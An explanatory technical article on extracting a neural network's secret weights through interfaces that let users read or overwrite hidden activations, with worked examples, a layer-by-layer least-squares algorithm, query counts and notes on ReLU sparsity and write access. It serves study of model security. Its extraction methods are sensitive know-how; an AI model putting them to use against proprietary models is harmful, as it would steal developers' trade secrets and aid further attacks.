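# Recovering a neural network's weights layer by layer through an interface that exposes its activations

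## What are weights and activations, and what would it mean to recover the weights?

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a neural network by someone who can send it inputs but cannot read its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, write that companies guard the weights because they are a trade secret and because anyone who has them can more easily craft inputs that fool the model or extract private training data from it. Most research on extraction assumes that the outsider sees only the network's final outputs. Some interfaces also return the numbers that pass between the network's layers, and some of these let the user overwrite them. With this access, much of the reconstruction consists of solving linear equations.

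### Layers and the numbers inside them

A layer takes in a vector x of n numbers and puts out a vector y of m numbers:

y = σ(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, and b, the bias, is a vector of m numbers. Row i of W and entry i of b belong to one neuron, which multiplies each input by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and then adds its bias. The results for all m neurons form the vector Wx + b, called the pre-activation. The layer then applies σ, a fixed nonlinear function, to each entry separately. Common choices are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, which maps every number into the range between −1 and 1. Without a nonlinear function, stacking layers would add nothing, because applying two matrices in turn is equivalent to applying a single matrix.

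The vector y is the layer's activation. Many researchers also call it a hidden state, although Carlini and colleagues use that term only for the pre-activation.

A network is a sequence of layers, each taking in the activation of the one before. The last layer usually leaves out σ. Carlini and colleagues would write a network with three inputs, four neurons in a hidden layer and two outputs as 3-4-2. Its first layer has 12 weights and 4 biases, and its second has 8 weights and 2 biases, for 26 parameters in all. Width is how many numbers a layer takes in or puts out, and depth is the number of layers, two in this example. The number of parameters grows much faster than width, since each matrix has as many entries as the product of the widths on either side of it. A 784-128-1 network, which can take in a 28 by 28 pixel image, has 100,480 weights and 129 biases.

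Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every user and input, while the network computes new activations for each input. A thousand different inputs to the 3-4-2 network produce a thousand sets of four hidden activations, all computed with the same 26 parameters. A developer can therefore publish activations without publishing the weights, though someone might still be able to work out the weights from the activations.

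### Three kinds of access

A still smaller network, 2-2-1, is enough to make the rest concrete. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

and its output is 3h₁ − h₂ + 1. For the input (2, 1) the hidden activation is (4, 3) and the output is 10.

With outputs-only access, the user chooses the input (2, 1) and sees only the output, 10. Carlini and colleagues work in this setting under assumptions that favor the attacker, who knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives the raw output of a network that runs in 64-bit arithmetic. With read access, the user also sees the hidden activation (4, 3). With write access, the user can also replace that vector, or add something to it, before the computation continues. Replacing it with (1, 0) changes the output to 4.

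A hook point is a place in the network where the interface lets users read or write activations. Developers open hook points so that researchers can study how a model works inside and auditors can examine more than its answers.

### Different weights, same outputs

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so someone who can see only a network's outputs cannot tell which set it uses, however many queries they make. The table shows the small network in its original form and in two altered forms.

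| Version | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Hidden activation at (2, 1) | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) | ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) | 3h₁ − h₂ + 1 | (4, 3) | 10 |
| Neurons swapped | ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) | ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) | −h₁ + 3h₂ + 1 | (3, 4) | 10 |
| First neuron scaled by 10 | ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂ + 10) | ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) | 0.3h₁ − h₂ + 1 | (40, 3) | 10 |

The swap doesn't change the network's output as long as each neuron keeps its own outgoing weight, because the next layer adds up the hidden neurons' contributions and the order of addition doesn't matter. A hidden layer of 128 neurons can be ordered in 128! ways, a number with 216 digits.

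The rescaling works because ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z) for any positive λ. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) states the general rule that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's function unchanged. The next layer's bias stays the same. A negative λ doesn't work. For example, if λ = −1 and z = 4, ReLU(λz) is 0 but λ·ReLU(z) is −4. Other nonlinear functions have other symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them. A tanh neuron can't be rescaled, but flipping the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two minus signs cancel.

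A ReLU network's outputs can't determine the order or scale of its hidden neurons, but they often determine everything else about its weights. Grillo and Montúfar proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width two or more has an open set of weights (a region with volume) that the outputs determine up to reordering and rescaling. Each hidden neuron has one free scale, so in the 3-4-2 network the outputs can determine 22 of the 26 parameters. But they also constructed an open set of networks whose outputs leave more parameters free than these scales, even though no smaller version of the same architecture could compute the same function.

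Reading the activations removes both ambiguities, scale and order. The three networks in the table agree on the output 10, but their hidden activations differ: (4, 3), (3, 4) and (40, 3). In general, suppose one candidate for a ReLU neuron has weights w and bias b and another has λw and λb. On any input that switches the neuron on, the first gives the reading w·x + b and the second gives λ times as much, so the two agree only if λ is 1. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) note in *Finite Probes Suffice* that reordering the neurons of a hidden layer also reorders the readings, so a swap is detectable unless the two neurons give identical readings on every input. They proved that, outside an exceptional set of measure zero, readings from every layer determine the exact weights when σ is a smooth, invertible function such as tanh or the similar sigmoid. Their theorem does not cover ReLU,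 where a neuron that never switches on returns only zeros, so its readings do not determine its weights.

The recovered matrices follow the order in which the interface lists the neurons. If the interface shuffled the neurons in some fixed way, the matrices would be shuffled too, and would work just as well.

### What counts as recovery

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, rank the possible goals by how demanding they are. The most demanding is exact extraction, which means recovering the same architecture with identical weights. They call this goal a strawman because the symmetries make it impossible for anyone who sees only a ReLU network's outputs. It becomes a reasonable goal with read access to the activations.

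Recovering the weights up to reordering and rescaling is nearly as good as recovering them exactly. Whoever has them can run the network, study it or train it further, and lacks only the neurons' original order and scale. Functional equivalence is a weaker standard, which two networks meet if they give the same output on every input, even if their weights differ. For example, one might contain an extra neuron that never switches on. Jagielski and colleagues showed that testing for functional equivalence is NP-hard even with both networks' weights in hand, so no known method is fast in all cases. Checking for a match up to order and scale, by contrast, is usually routine. It involves scaling each neuron's incoming weights to length one, adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate, and pairing up the neurons.

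Computers round numbers, so experiments need a tolerance when comparing two networks' outputs. Carlini and colleagues call two networks f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for an input x drawn from that set. If δ = 0, the bound holds except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

Two goals lower in the ranking do not involve the original weights. Fidelity means that the copy gives the same answers as the original on some chosen range of inputs, mistakes included. Task accuracy means only that the copy is right about as often. The usual way to achieve either is distillation, which means training a second network on the first one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, drew more than 16 million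 exchanges from its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the model remains a black box to whoever distils it, though people often call this model theft in public debate. The second network has its own weights and may have a quite different architecture.

Could a distiller reach the original function anyway, just by asking more questions? Not with any guarantee. Sarangi and colleagues proved that for any finite list of inputs there are two different ReLU networks, with three hidden neurons each, that agree on the whole list. The construction fits on one line:

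ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

This function is zero everywhere except between 1 and 3, where it rises to a peak of 1. Someone who tests only inputs outside that interval will conclude that the network always returns zero. Testing more inputs does not solve the problem, because a narrower peak can fit between them. Jagielski and colleagues also cite a theorem that a broad class of learning methods, including ordinary gradient descent, needs a number of samples exponential in depth to learn deep networks with random weights. Trained networks are not random and may well be easier to imitate, so the theorem is a warning about the general case and does not predict how hard a particular model will be to imitate. Training is also partly random, and two runs on the same data end at different weights, so a distilled model can be an excellent substitute for the original and still reveal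 almost nothing about its weights.

### Solving for unknown weights

Exact recovery relies on solving linear equations. A neuron with n inputs has n weights and one bias, which makes n + 1 unknowns. Each sample, a pair of a known input and the pre-activation it produced, gives one linear equation in those unknowns. If n + 1 of the equations are independent, they have exactly one solution.

Suppose we don't know the formula for the first neuron of the small network. The inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) all give it positive pre-activations, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the readings of 3, 2 and 4 are the pre-activations.

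w₁ + b = 3

w₁ + w₂ + b = 2

2w₁ + w₂ + b = 4

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₂ = −1. Subtracting the second from the third gives w₁ = 2, and then b must be 1. Carlini and colleagues recover the weights and bias of a network with no hidden layer in the same way. They count one query for each input number, and the bias takes one more.

The equations must be independent to determine the weights. If the inputs had been (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), the readings would have been 3, 4 and 5, which a different neuron, x₁ + 2, fits equally well. These three inputs lie on a straight line, so the third equation follows from the other two. A set of inputs has full rank when it is varied enough to leave only one solution.

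In practice there are usually more samples than unknowns, and the readings contain small errors from rounding or from noise. No choice of weights then satisfies every equation. Least squares picks the weights and bias that make the sum of the squared misfits, (w·xᵢ + b − zᵢ)² over all samples i, as small as possible. Write each sample as a row (xᵢ, 1) of a matrix X, collect the readings in a vector z and the unknowns in a vector u. The answer is

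u = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz

and the inverse exists exactly when the inputs have full rank. If the readings are perfect, the surplus equations agree with the rest and least squares returns the true weights. If the errors are independent and centre on zero, they partly cancel, and the error in the result shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples. Surplus equations are also a check on the formula itself, since a large misfit that more data does not cure suggests that the layer computes something other than Wx + b.

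More samples help less when the inputs hardly vary. If the last of the three points is moved slightly off the line, to (3, 2.01), the inputs have full rank again. The true reading there is 4.99. If it is misread as 5.00, the solution changes from the correct weights (2, −1) and bias 1 to weights (1, 0) and bias 2, so an error of 0.01 in one reading causes an error of 1 in every unknown. The condition number of a linear system measures how strongly it can magnify small errors.

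## How does reading activations turn weight recovery into linear equations?

A user with read access can see both the vector that enters each layer and the vector that leaves it. Only the nonlinear function σ separates these readings from linear equations in the weights. If σ never gives the same value for two different numbers, it has an inverse σ⁻¹, and a user who knows which function the network uses can undo it:

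σ⁻¹(y) = Wx + b

With x and y known, these are the same linear equations as before, and n + 1 independent samples determine the weights and bias of a neuron with n inputs. Every neuron in a layer receives the same inputs, so the same samples determine the weights and biases of the whole layer. A layer with 784 inputs needs 785 samples, regardless of how many neurons it has.

This observation predates today's model interfaces. *SEEK* (2022), an attack on cryptographic protocols for querying a model privately, first extracts each layer's inputs and outputs, then solves the same equations. That extraction takes special effort, whereas an interface with read access returns the values directly.

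### The algorithm, line by line

Sarangi and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1 of *Finite Probes Suffice*. The user sends N inputs to a network with L layers and records every layer's activations for each input. Let Xᵢ be the matrix whose N columns are the activations of layer i. The eight lines of the algorithm are as follows.

1. Let X₀ be the matrix of the inputs themselves.
2. Start a loop over the layers, with i running from 0 to L − 1.
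3. Add a row of ones to the bottom of Xᵢ and call the result X̄ᵢ. The ones multiply the bias, so W and b can sit side by side in a single matrix B = (W b).
4. Apply σ⁻¹ to every entry of Xᵢ₊₁. This gives the pre-activations Zᵢ₊₁, which equal BX̄ᵢ.
5. Multiply Zᵢ₊₁ by the pseudoinverse of X̄ᵢ to get B. When X̄ᵢ has full rank, the pseudoinverse is X̄ᵢᵀ(X̄ᵢX̄ᵢᵀ)⁻¹, so this is ordinary least squares with the samples in columns instead of rows.
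6. Split B into W, which is everything but the last column, and b, which is the last column.
7. Go back to line 3 for the next layer, until none is left.
8. Return all the matrices.

Line 3 takes its input from the interface, never from the layers the algorithm has already recovered. An error in the second layer therefore can't spread to the third, and the loop could run in any order. Extraction from outputs alone doesn't have these advantages. Jagielski and colleagues also use least squares for the second layer of a two-layer network, but only after a harder procedure has found the first.

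Each query produces a sample at every layer, so the same queries can be used to recover all the layers. The number of queries needed therefore depends on the widest layer input, not on the network's depth. For a 784-128-1 network, 785 queries recover all 100,609 parameters. Ten more hidden layers of 128 neurons would add 165,120 parameters but require no additional queries.

### A worked example

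For example, a layer might have two inputs and two tanh neurons, with W = [[1, −2], [3, 0.5]] and b = [0.5, −1]. Recovering W and b requires three samples.

| Input | Reading, tanh(Wx + b) | Pre-activation after inverting tanh |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.4621, −0.7616) | (0.5, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (0.9051, 0.9640) | (1.5, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.9051, −0.4621) | (−1.5, −0.5) |

At the input (0, 0), the pre-activations equal the bias. Subtracting the bias from the pre-activations at (1, 0) gives (1, 3), the first column of W, and subtracting it from those at (0, 1) gives (−2, 0.5), the second column. Deeper in the network, a user who can read activations but not set them has to use whatever vectors the earlier layers produce. The equations are the same, but these vectors are rarely as simple, so solving for W usually requires the matrix inverse in line 5.

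Inverting tanh amplifies errors in the readings. The curve flattens towards 1 and −1, so a small error in a reading y becomes a larger error in the pre-activation. The error grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − y²), which is about 14 at a pre-activation of 2 and about 5,500 at 5. Samples with moderate pre-activations therefore give much more accurate equations than samples with extreme ones.

### When ReLU hides the negative values

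ReLU has no inverse, since every negative pre-activation gives zero. If the layer above used ReLU, the same three inputs would give readings of 0, 2 and 0 for the second neuron. That leaves one equation, w₁ + b = 2, and two inequalities, b ≤ 0 and w₂ + b ≤ 0. The inputs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 0) do better, because the neuron is on for all of them:

w₁ + w₂ + b = 2.5

2w₁ + b = 5

w₁ + b = 2

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives w₁ = 3. Then b = −1, and the first equation gives w₂ = 0.5.

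These inputs don't fully determine the first neuron's parameters. Its pre-activations are −0.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The two positive readings give w₁ = 1 and b = 0.5, but the zero at (1, 1) implies only that w₂ is at most −1.5. A fourth input, (2, 1), gives a reading of 0.5, so w₂ = −2. Each ReLU neuron has its own set of usable samples, so line 5 of the algorithm has to run once per neuron, on the columns where that neuron is on, instead of once per layer.

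How many extra samples does this take? Suppose a neuron is on for a fraction p of the samples, independently from one sample to the next, and that its usable inputs are varied enough to be independent equations. Of N samples about pN are usable, so on average it needs

N = (n + 1)/p

A neuron with 784 inputs that is on half the time needs 1,570 samples on average instead of 785. A careful user would want some margin, so that no neuron in the layer falls short by bad luck. By a standard bound on binomial counts, the probability that a neuron has n or fewer usable samples is at most

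exp(−(pN − n)² / 2pN)

whenever pN is larger than n. Multiplying by the number of neurons bounds the probability that any of them falls short. For 128 such neurons, about 1,830 samples bring it below 1%, only 17% more than the average for one neuron. Luck matters little in a wide layer. The cost depends mostly on p, and the neuron that fires least often sets it for the whole layer.

In language models p can be small. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and ReLU layers of 5,632 neurons. Without a training penalty on large activations, an average of 911 neurons per layer (16%) were on for each token (a word or piece of a word), so recovering a neuron with the average firing rate would take about six times as many samples as it would without ReLU. A mild penalty brought the average below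 30 neurons, which would raise the number of samples to more than 180 times as many. Neurons that fire less often than average would take even more. In the penalised model, far more neurons fired on the first few tokens of a text than on later ones, which suggests that many short texts would yield usable samples faster than a few long ones.

Some neurons may never fire on the user's inputs. Each zero reading then gives only an inequality, w·x + b ≤ 0, and no number of these inequalities can determine the weights or even rule out that they are all zero. The neuron's outgoing weights also stay unknown, because they only multiply zeros. The user can still recover the rest of the next layer after dropping the row of zeros from its input matrix. A copy of the network with zeros in place of the unknown weights matches the original on every input that leaves the neuron off, but may differ from it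 on an input that switches the neuron on.

Collecting other kinds of text may not help much. *Aurora* (2026), a paper about a training optimizer, reports a search for dead neurons in the open-weight model Rnj-1, using datasets of code, mathematics and natural language. Many neurons in the early layers were dead, but beyond layer ten fewer than 0.1% were. More than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on every dataset. The paper counts a neuron as dead if its activity falls below certain thresholds, even if it sometimes fires, so some of these neurons might still give faint readings.

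### What the theorem requires

For networks without this problem, the exact-recovery theorem of Sarangi and colleagues also gives the number of samples Algorithm 1 needs, which is the greatest width plus one. The full version of the theorem counts only the widths of the layers' inputs, so a wide final output doesn't increase this number. The sampled inputs must be distinct and have full rank, which is true of almost any random choice. The theorem also excludes an exceptional set of weights and requires σ to be analytic, injective and non-polynomial, like tanh and the sigmoid.

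Injective means that different pre-activations give different outputs, so line 4 can invert σ. It also means that two different sample inputs x and x′ give the same layer output only if W(x − x′) = 0, which almost no W satisfies.

The non-polynomial condition is needed because a layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, so they must have full rank as well. For example, σ(z) = z³ is analytic and injective, but it fails when the first layer has one input and four neurons. Each activation has the form (wx + b)³, which is a combination of 1, x, x² and x³. The second layer needs five independent rows, four for the activations and one for the row of ones, but all five are combinations of the same four functions, so at most four can be independent. The second layer's weights therefore could not be recovered, however many samples the user collected.

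A non-polynomial σ has no such ceiling. To prove this, Sarangi and colleagues take K samples and project them onto a line in such a way that they land on distinct numbers t₁, …, t_K. Suppose that some fixed coefficients c₁, …, c_K made the sum of cⱼσ(β + αtⱼ) zero for every α and β. Expanding the sum in powers of α gives, for each power k,

σ⁽ᵏ⁾(β) · (c₁t₁ᵏ + … + c_Kt_Kᵏ) = 0

where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. Because σ is not a polynomial, some β makes σ and its first K − 1 derivatives all nonzero, so the bracket must be zero for every k from 0 to K − 1. Those K equations have only one solution when the tⱼ are distinct, namely that every cⱼ is zero. So no linear relation among the samples can hold for all possible neurons, and some choice of weights gives full rank.

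The analytic condition helps show that almost all weights give full rank. An analytic function equals its power series around every point, and if it is nonzero anywhere, it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. The determinant that tests for full rank is an analytic function of the weights, and some weights make it nonzero.

A result that holds for "almost all" weights may not hold for a trained network, because trained weights are not random draws. For instance, a network might contain two identical neurons, and then the readings would determine only the sum of their outgoing weights. But the user has X̄ᵢ for every layer and can compute its rank before solving. If the rank is full and σ is invertible, the solution is unique for that network.

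The bound is also tight, because one sample fewer can fail to determine the weights. For a 1-m-1 tanh network with only m samples, the hidden activations and the row of ones form a matrix with m + 1 rows and m columns, so some nontrivial combination of the rows is zero in every column. Adding the coefficients of that combination to the output neuron's weights and bias leaves every reading unchanged. For example, if the network has one hidden neuron that reads 0.5 at the only sample, raising its outgoing weight by 2 and lowering the output bias by 1 leaves the output at that sample unchanged. Such adjustments alter the output elsewhere, because m different tanh curves and a constant are linearly independent functions. The argument works for every choice of m samples and for almost every network of this shape.

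### How many outputs would do the same job?

Sarangi and colleagues prove that 2q + 1 generic samples are enough for a user who sees only outputs to identify the function of an analytic network with q parameters. The factor of two comes from comparing two candidate networks, which together have 2q parameters. Each generic input removes at least one dimension from the set of pairs that compute different functions but have agreed on every sample so far, so no such pair is left after 2q + 1 inputs. The number can't be much lower in general, because for one-hidden-layer networks with sine neurons, the paper constructs whole regions of sample sets of size 2q − 2 that fail to tell two networks apart.

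For a 784-128-1 tanh network, the outputs-only bound is 201,219 samples, compared with 785 when activations can be read. Adding ten more hidden layers of 128 neurons raises the outputs-only bound to 531,459, while the number needed with activations stays at 785.

The linear equations also provide a method for computing the weights, whereas the 2q + 1 theorem guarantees only that the samples contain enough information to determine them. Earlier work such as *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) also lacked a method. It proved that one fixed, finite set of inputs can identify every tanh or sigmoid network with a single hidden layer and no redundant neurons. For deep tanh networks, Grohs and Trödler (2026) show in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* that 2q + 1 outputs determine the weights up to the order and signs of the hidden neurons, as long as no hidden neuron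 has only zero incoming or only zero outgoing weights and no two neurons in a layer are equal up to sign. They also prove that two standard fitting methods, projected gradient descent and projected Gauss–Newton, converge to the right weights if the starting guess is close enough. Solving the linear equations doesn't require such a guess, which someone who knows nothing about the weights wouldn't have.

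Most of the proven saving in samples depends on inverting σ. A separate theorem by Sarangi and colleagues covers read access to networks with any analytic σ, invertible or not, and requires q + r + 1 samples, where r is the number of parameters in the largest layer. A 1-4-4-1 network has 33 parameters, 20 of them in the second layer, so it needs 54 samples, compared with 67 from outputs alone and 5 when σ is invertible. This matters because many recent language models use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that isn't invertible, since it dips below zero before rising and so takes some values twice. A hook point that returns the pre-activation avoids the problem because σ no longer has to be inverted.

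### Why the ReLU guarantee is approximate

ReLU is neither analytic nor injective, and no fixed number of samples can identify every ReLU network exactly, even with read access. A neuron that computes ReLU(x − c), with c larger than every sampled input, returns only zeros, and the zeros don't reveal how much larger c is. So Sarangi and colleagues prove an approximate statement instead. They draw the samples at random from some distribution of inputs and ask for a guarantee with two tolerances, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network that matches all the readings must agree with the original, at every layer, on all but a fraction ε of inputs from that distribution. The number of samples that suffices is

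N = (6/ε) · (q ln(24eℓ/ε) + ln(2/δ))

where ℓ is the number of neurons, counting the outputs, and e is 2.718…. For fixed tolerances this grows no faster than q ln q.

At each input, a network matches the original if its weights pass a set of linear tests, with an equation for every neuron that is on and an inequality for every neuron that is off. The proof bounds how many patterns of passing and failing the possible networks could produce on a given set of inputs. More parameters allow more patterns, which take more random samples to cover, so the count grows with q rather than the width. With outputs alone, the tests become polynomials whose degree grows with depth, which multiplies the main term by the number of layers, L.

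The table applies the bounds to a 1-4-4-1 network, with both tolerances at 0.01 for ReLU.

| Access | σ | Samples that suffice | What they identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Analytic, injective, non-polynomial | 5 | Exact weights, for almost every network |
| Read | Any analytic | 54 | The function, for every network |
| Outputs only | Any analytic | 67 | The function, for every network |
| Read | ReLU | about 221,000 | The function and hidden activations, on 99% of inputs |
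| Outputs only | ReLU | about 762,000 | The function, on 99% of inputs |

The count rises to six figures because it covers the worst case, which includes networks with neurons that fire on barely more than 1% of inputs. It is a poor estimate for a network whose neurons all fire often, where the earlier count applies. A neuron's weights can be recovered exactly once it has n + 1 independent positive readings, and the user can check whether each neuron has enough.

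### Two experiments on small networks

Sarangi and colleagues compared the two kinds of access on small synthetic networks by training student networks to imitate a teacher. They trained one student on only the teacher's outputs and fitted each layer of the other separately, using the teacher's activations as that layer's inputs and targets. Both fits minimized squared error, so the experiments test layer-by-layer fitting in general, not the exact solution in Algorithm 1.

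In the first experiment, the teacher was a 1-4-4-1 tanh network. The researchers drew samples between −1 and 1 but measured the error between −3 and 3, where a student that had merely fitted the data would diverge from the teacher. The student given activations reproduced the teacher essentially exactly once it had enough samples. With outputs alone, the error fell slowly and stayed substantially larger. Since 67 generic outputs already determine the function of such a network, a student that still fails with more than 67 has enough information but lacks a good fitting method.

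In the second experiment, the teacher was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of width 4, whose weights made its output a sawtooth with many breakpoints. The student given only outputs never reproduced the sawtooth. The student given activations reproduced it almost exactly from far fewer samples, and also did better outside the training range. The researchers chose the sawtooth because it is hard to learn from outputs, and they note that so many breakpoints are atypical.

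Both results agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence of how well the best attack using only outputs could do. The networks had a few dozen parameters, and the baseline was ordinary training from random starting weights, which is much weaker than an attack designed for extraction.

### When natural inputs leave directions out

The theorem lets the user pick inputs at random from a region with volume, but someone who queries a language model sends text, and the resulting activations may barely vary in some directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effective rank, meaning the number of singular values above 0.01, for 200 ordinary prompts at three depths in each of two models. It was between 57 and 63 out of 4,096 in a Llama model and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model. These numbers overstate the problem,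 because a direction below the cutoff may be weak without being absent, and if each prompt contributed one vector, the rank could not have exceeded 200 in any model. But the unevenness is not limited to that small sample, since *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports comparatively low effective rank in Llama-3.1-8B for the attention outputs of every layer.

If the samples miss a direction entirely, line 5 of the algorithm still returns a matrix that fits the data perfectly. For example, sampling the second neuron of the worked example, which has weights (3, 0.5) and bias −1, at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) gives readings of 2, 5 and 8. These fix w₁ = 3 and b = −1 but don't constrain w₂, so the pseudoinverse sets w₂ to zero. The recovered neuron is right when x₂ is zero and otherwise wrong by 0.5x₂. In general, the algorithm returns BP instead of B, where P is the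 projection onto the directions that the samples cover. A perfect fit is therefore evidence of correct weights only if the inputs also have full rank.

If the activations vary by about s along some direction and the readings contain independent errors of size η, then N samples leave an error of roughly η/(s√N) in the weights along that direction, so the error grows gradually as s shrinks. If the readings were exact, even a tiny s would be enough to recover the weights. With rounded readings, if the activations vary a hundred times less along one direction than along another, the first direction needs ten thousand times as many samples for the same accuracy.

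A recovered matrix can still make a good copy if it is wrong only in directions the model hardly uses. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports a similar effect for matrices that translate GPT-2 Small's hidden states into next-token predictions. A matrix limited to rank 64 came within 7% of an unrestricted one on the paper's measure of error, even though the unrestricted matrix was not close to low rank. The two matrices only had to agree on activations that the model produces. Such a copy may be enough for someone who wants a working substitute, but not for someone who wants the actual weights or needs to know what the model does with unusual inputs.

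Engineers who fit matrices to activations often have the same problem, and they add a small constant to the diagonal of X̄X̄ᵀ before inverting it. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) does this with closely related matrices. This damping keeps the arithmetic stable, but it can't add information missing from the samples, and it pulls the weights towards zero in directions the samples barely cover. Inputs unlike ordinary text, such as random strings of tokens, may cover more directions. A user with write access can set the missing directions directly.

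## What does writing activations add to reading them?

Write access lets the user choose a layer's input, and simple inputs are enough to recover the weights. If the layer computes Wx + b, writing the zero vector returns b. Writing the unit vector eⱼ, which has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, returns column j of W plus b, and subtracting b leaves the column. A layer with n inputs therefore takes n + 1 samples.

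The earlier worked example with a 2 by 2 tanh layer used these inputs, which gave the bias (0.5, −1) and the columns (1, 3) and (−2, 0.5). If the layer were deep inside a network, natural inputs might never produce the vector (1, 0) there, but a user with write access could insert it directly.

Each write produces an equation for every neuron in the layer. If the interface lets the user overwrite every layer's input and read every layer's output in the same run, one run yields a sample for each layer. The number of runs needed is then the greatest input width plus one, the same as for reading.

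At a network's own input, this method is already in the literature. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, use it as a subroutine wherever a function f is a weighted sum plus a constant in the neighbourhood of a point x. They query x and the n points x + εeⱼ, and then compute

wⱼ = (f(x + εeⱼ) − f(x)) / ε

b = f(x) − (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

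Sarangi and colleagues use the same arrangement of points to prove that inputs with full rank exist. Neither paper states a theorem for hidden layers, but extending the arrangement to them takes only a short derivation and no new mathematics. Carlini and colleagues compare extraction to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which an attacker picks the messages that a cipher encrypts, and the network's layers to the cipher's rounds. In those terms, a user who can write and read activations at every layer can attack each round separately.

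### Adding a vector instead of replacing one

Some interfaces only let the user add a vector v to the natural activation x. Running the same input with and without the addition gives two pre-activations, and their difference no longer contains x or b:

(W(x + v) + b) − (Wx + b) = Wv

When v = eⱼ, the difference is column j of W. Suppose the natural input to the 2 by 2 layer is (0.4, 0.2), which gives the pre-activation (0.5, 0.3). Adding (1, 0) to the input changes the pre-activation to (1.5, 3.3), and adding (0, 1) instead changes it to (−1.5, 0.8). The differences are (1, 3) and (−2, 0.5), as before.

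To find b, the user also needs x. If the interface returns x, then b = (0.5, 0.3) − W(0.4, 0.2) = (0.5, −1). The user can then also replace x with any vector u by adding u − x, so adding is as powerful as replacing. If the interface doesn't return x, the user learns W and the sum Wx + b, but can't find b until they can compute x using the weights of the earlier layers.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library for reading and overwriting the inputs and outputs of a model's components, and a service that runs such experiments remotely on large models. In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model produce "lie" rather than "truth". These neurons are inputs to a single matrix. Setting one input to 1 and all the others to 0, then saving the matrix's output, would return one column of the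 matrix. Llama's weights are already public, but the same commands would work on a model whose weights are secret, behind the same interface.

Published experiments on recovering weights through writes are scarce. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related attack that disturbs a computation so that an intermediate value changes sign. Flipping the sign of one entry xⱼ of a layer's input adds −2xⱼeⱼ to that input, so it changes the pre-activation by −2xⱼ times column j of the weight matrix. This gives the attacker much less control than an interface that accepts arbitrary vectors, because they can't choose the size of the change and a flip does nothing if xⱼ is zero. Even so, Breier and colleagues recovered the parameters of their test networks with an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, which supports the principle that controlled changes to intermediate values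 can reveal weights very precisely.

### Why chosen inputs work better than natural ones

The zero vector and the unit vectors have full rank regardless of the rest of the network. The exact-recovery theorem for read access excludes an exceptional set of weights and all polynomial σ, but write access makes both exclusions unnecessary. For example, readings alone can't separate the outgoing weights of two identical neurons, but a user can separate them by writing 1 to one neuron and 0 to the other.

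Choosing the inputs also limits how much a reading error can change the recovered weights. In the earlier example with three inputs almost on a line, the system's condition number is about 2,000, and misreading one number by 0.01 changed every unknown by 1. With the zero vector and two unit vectors as inputs, the condition number is about 3.7, and the same misreading changes no weight by more than 0.01.

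The unit vectors are easy to work with but not optimal. Every weight depends on the same reading at zero, so an error in that reading shifts them all, and the condition number rises to roughly n + 2 in a layer with n inputs. Other vectors can bring it down to 1. For a layer with three inputs, one such set is

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1)

Each unknown is then an average of all four readings, with some signs reversed. If the readings have independent errors of typical size η, each weight has an error of η/2, compared with 1.4η for the unit vectors. Similar sets of +1s and −1s exist whenever n + 1 is a power of two, and they give each weight an error of η/√(n + 1). With 1,023 inputs, the error is η/32, using the same number of samples as the unit vectors.

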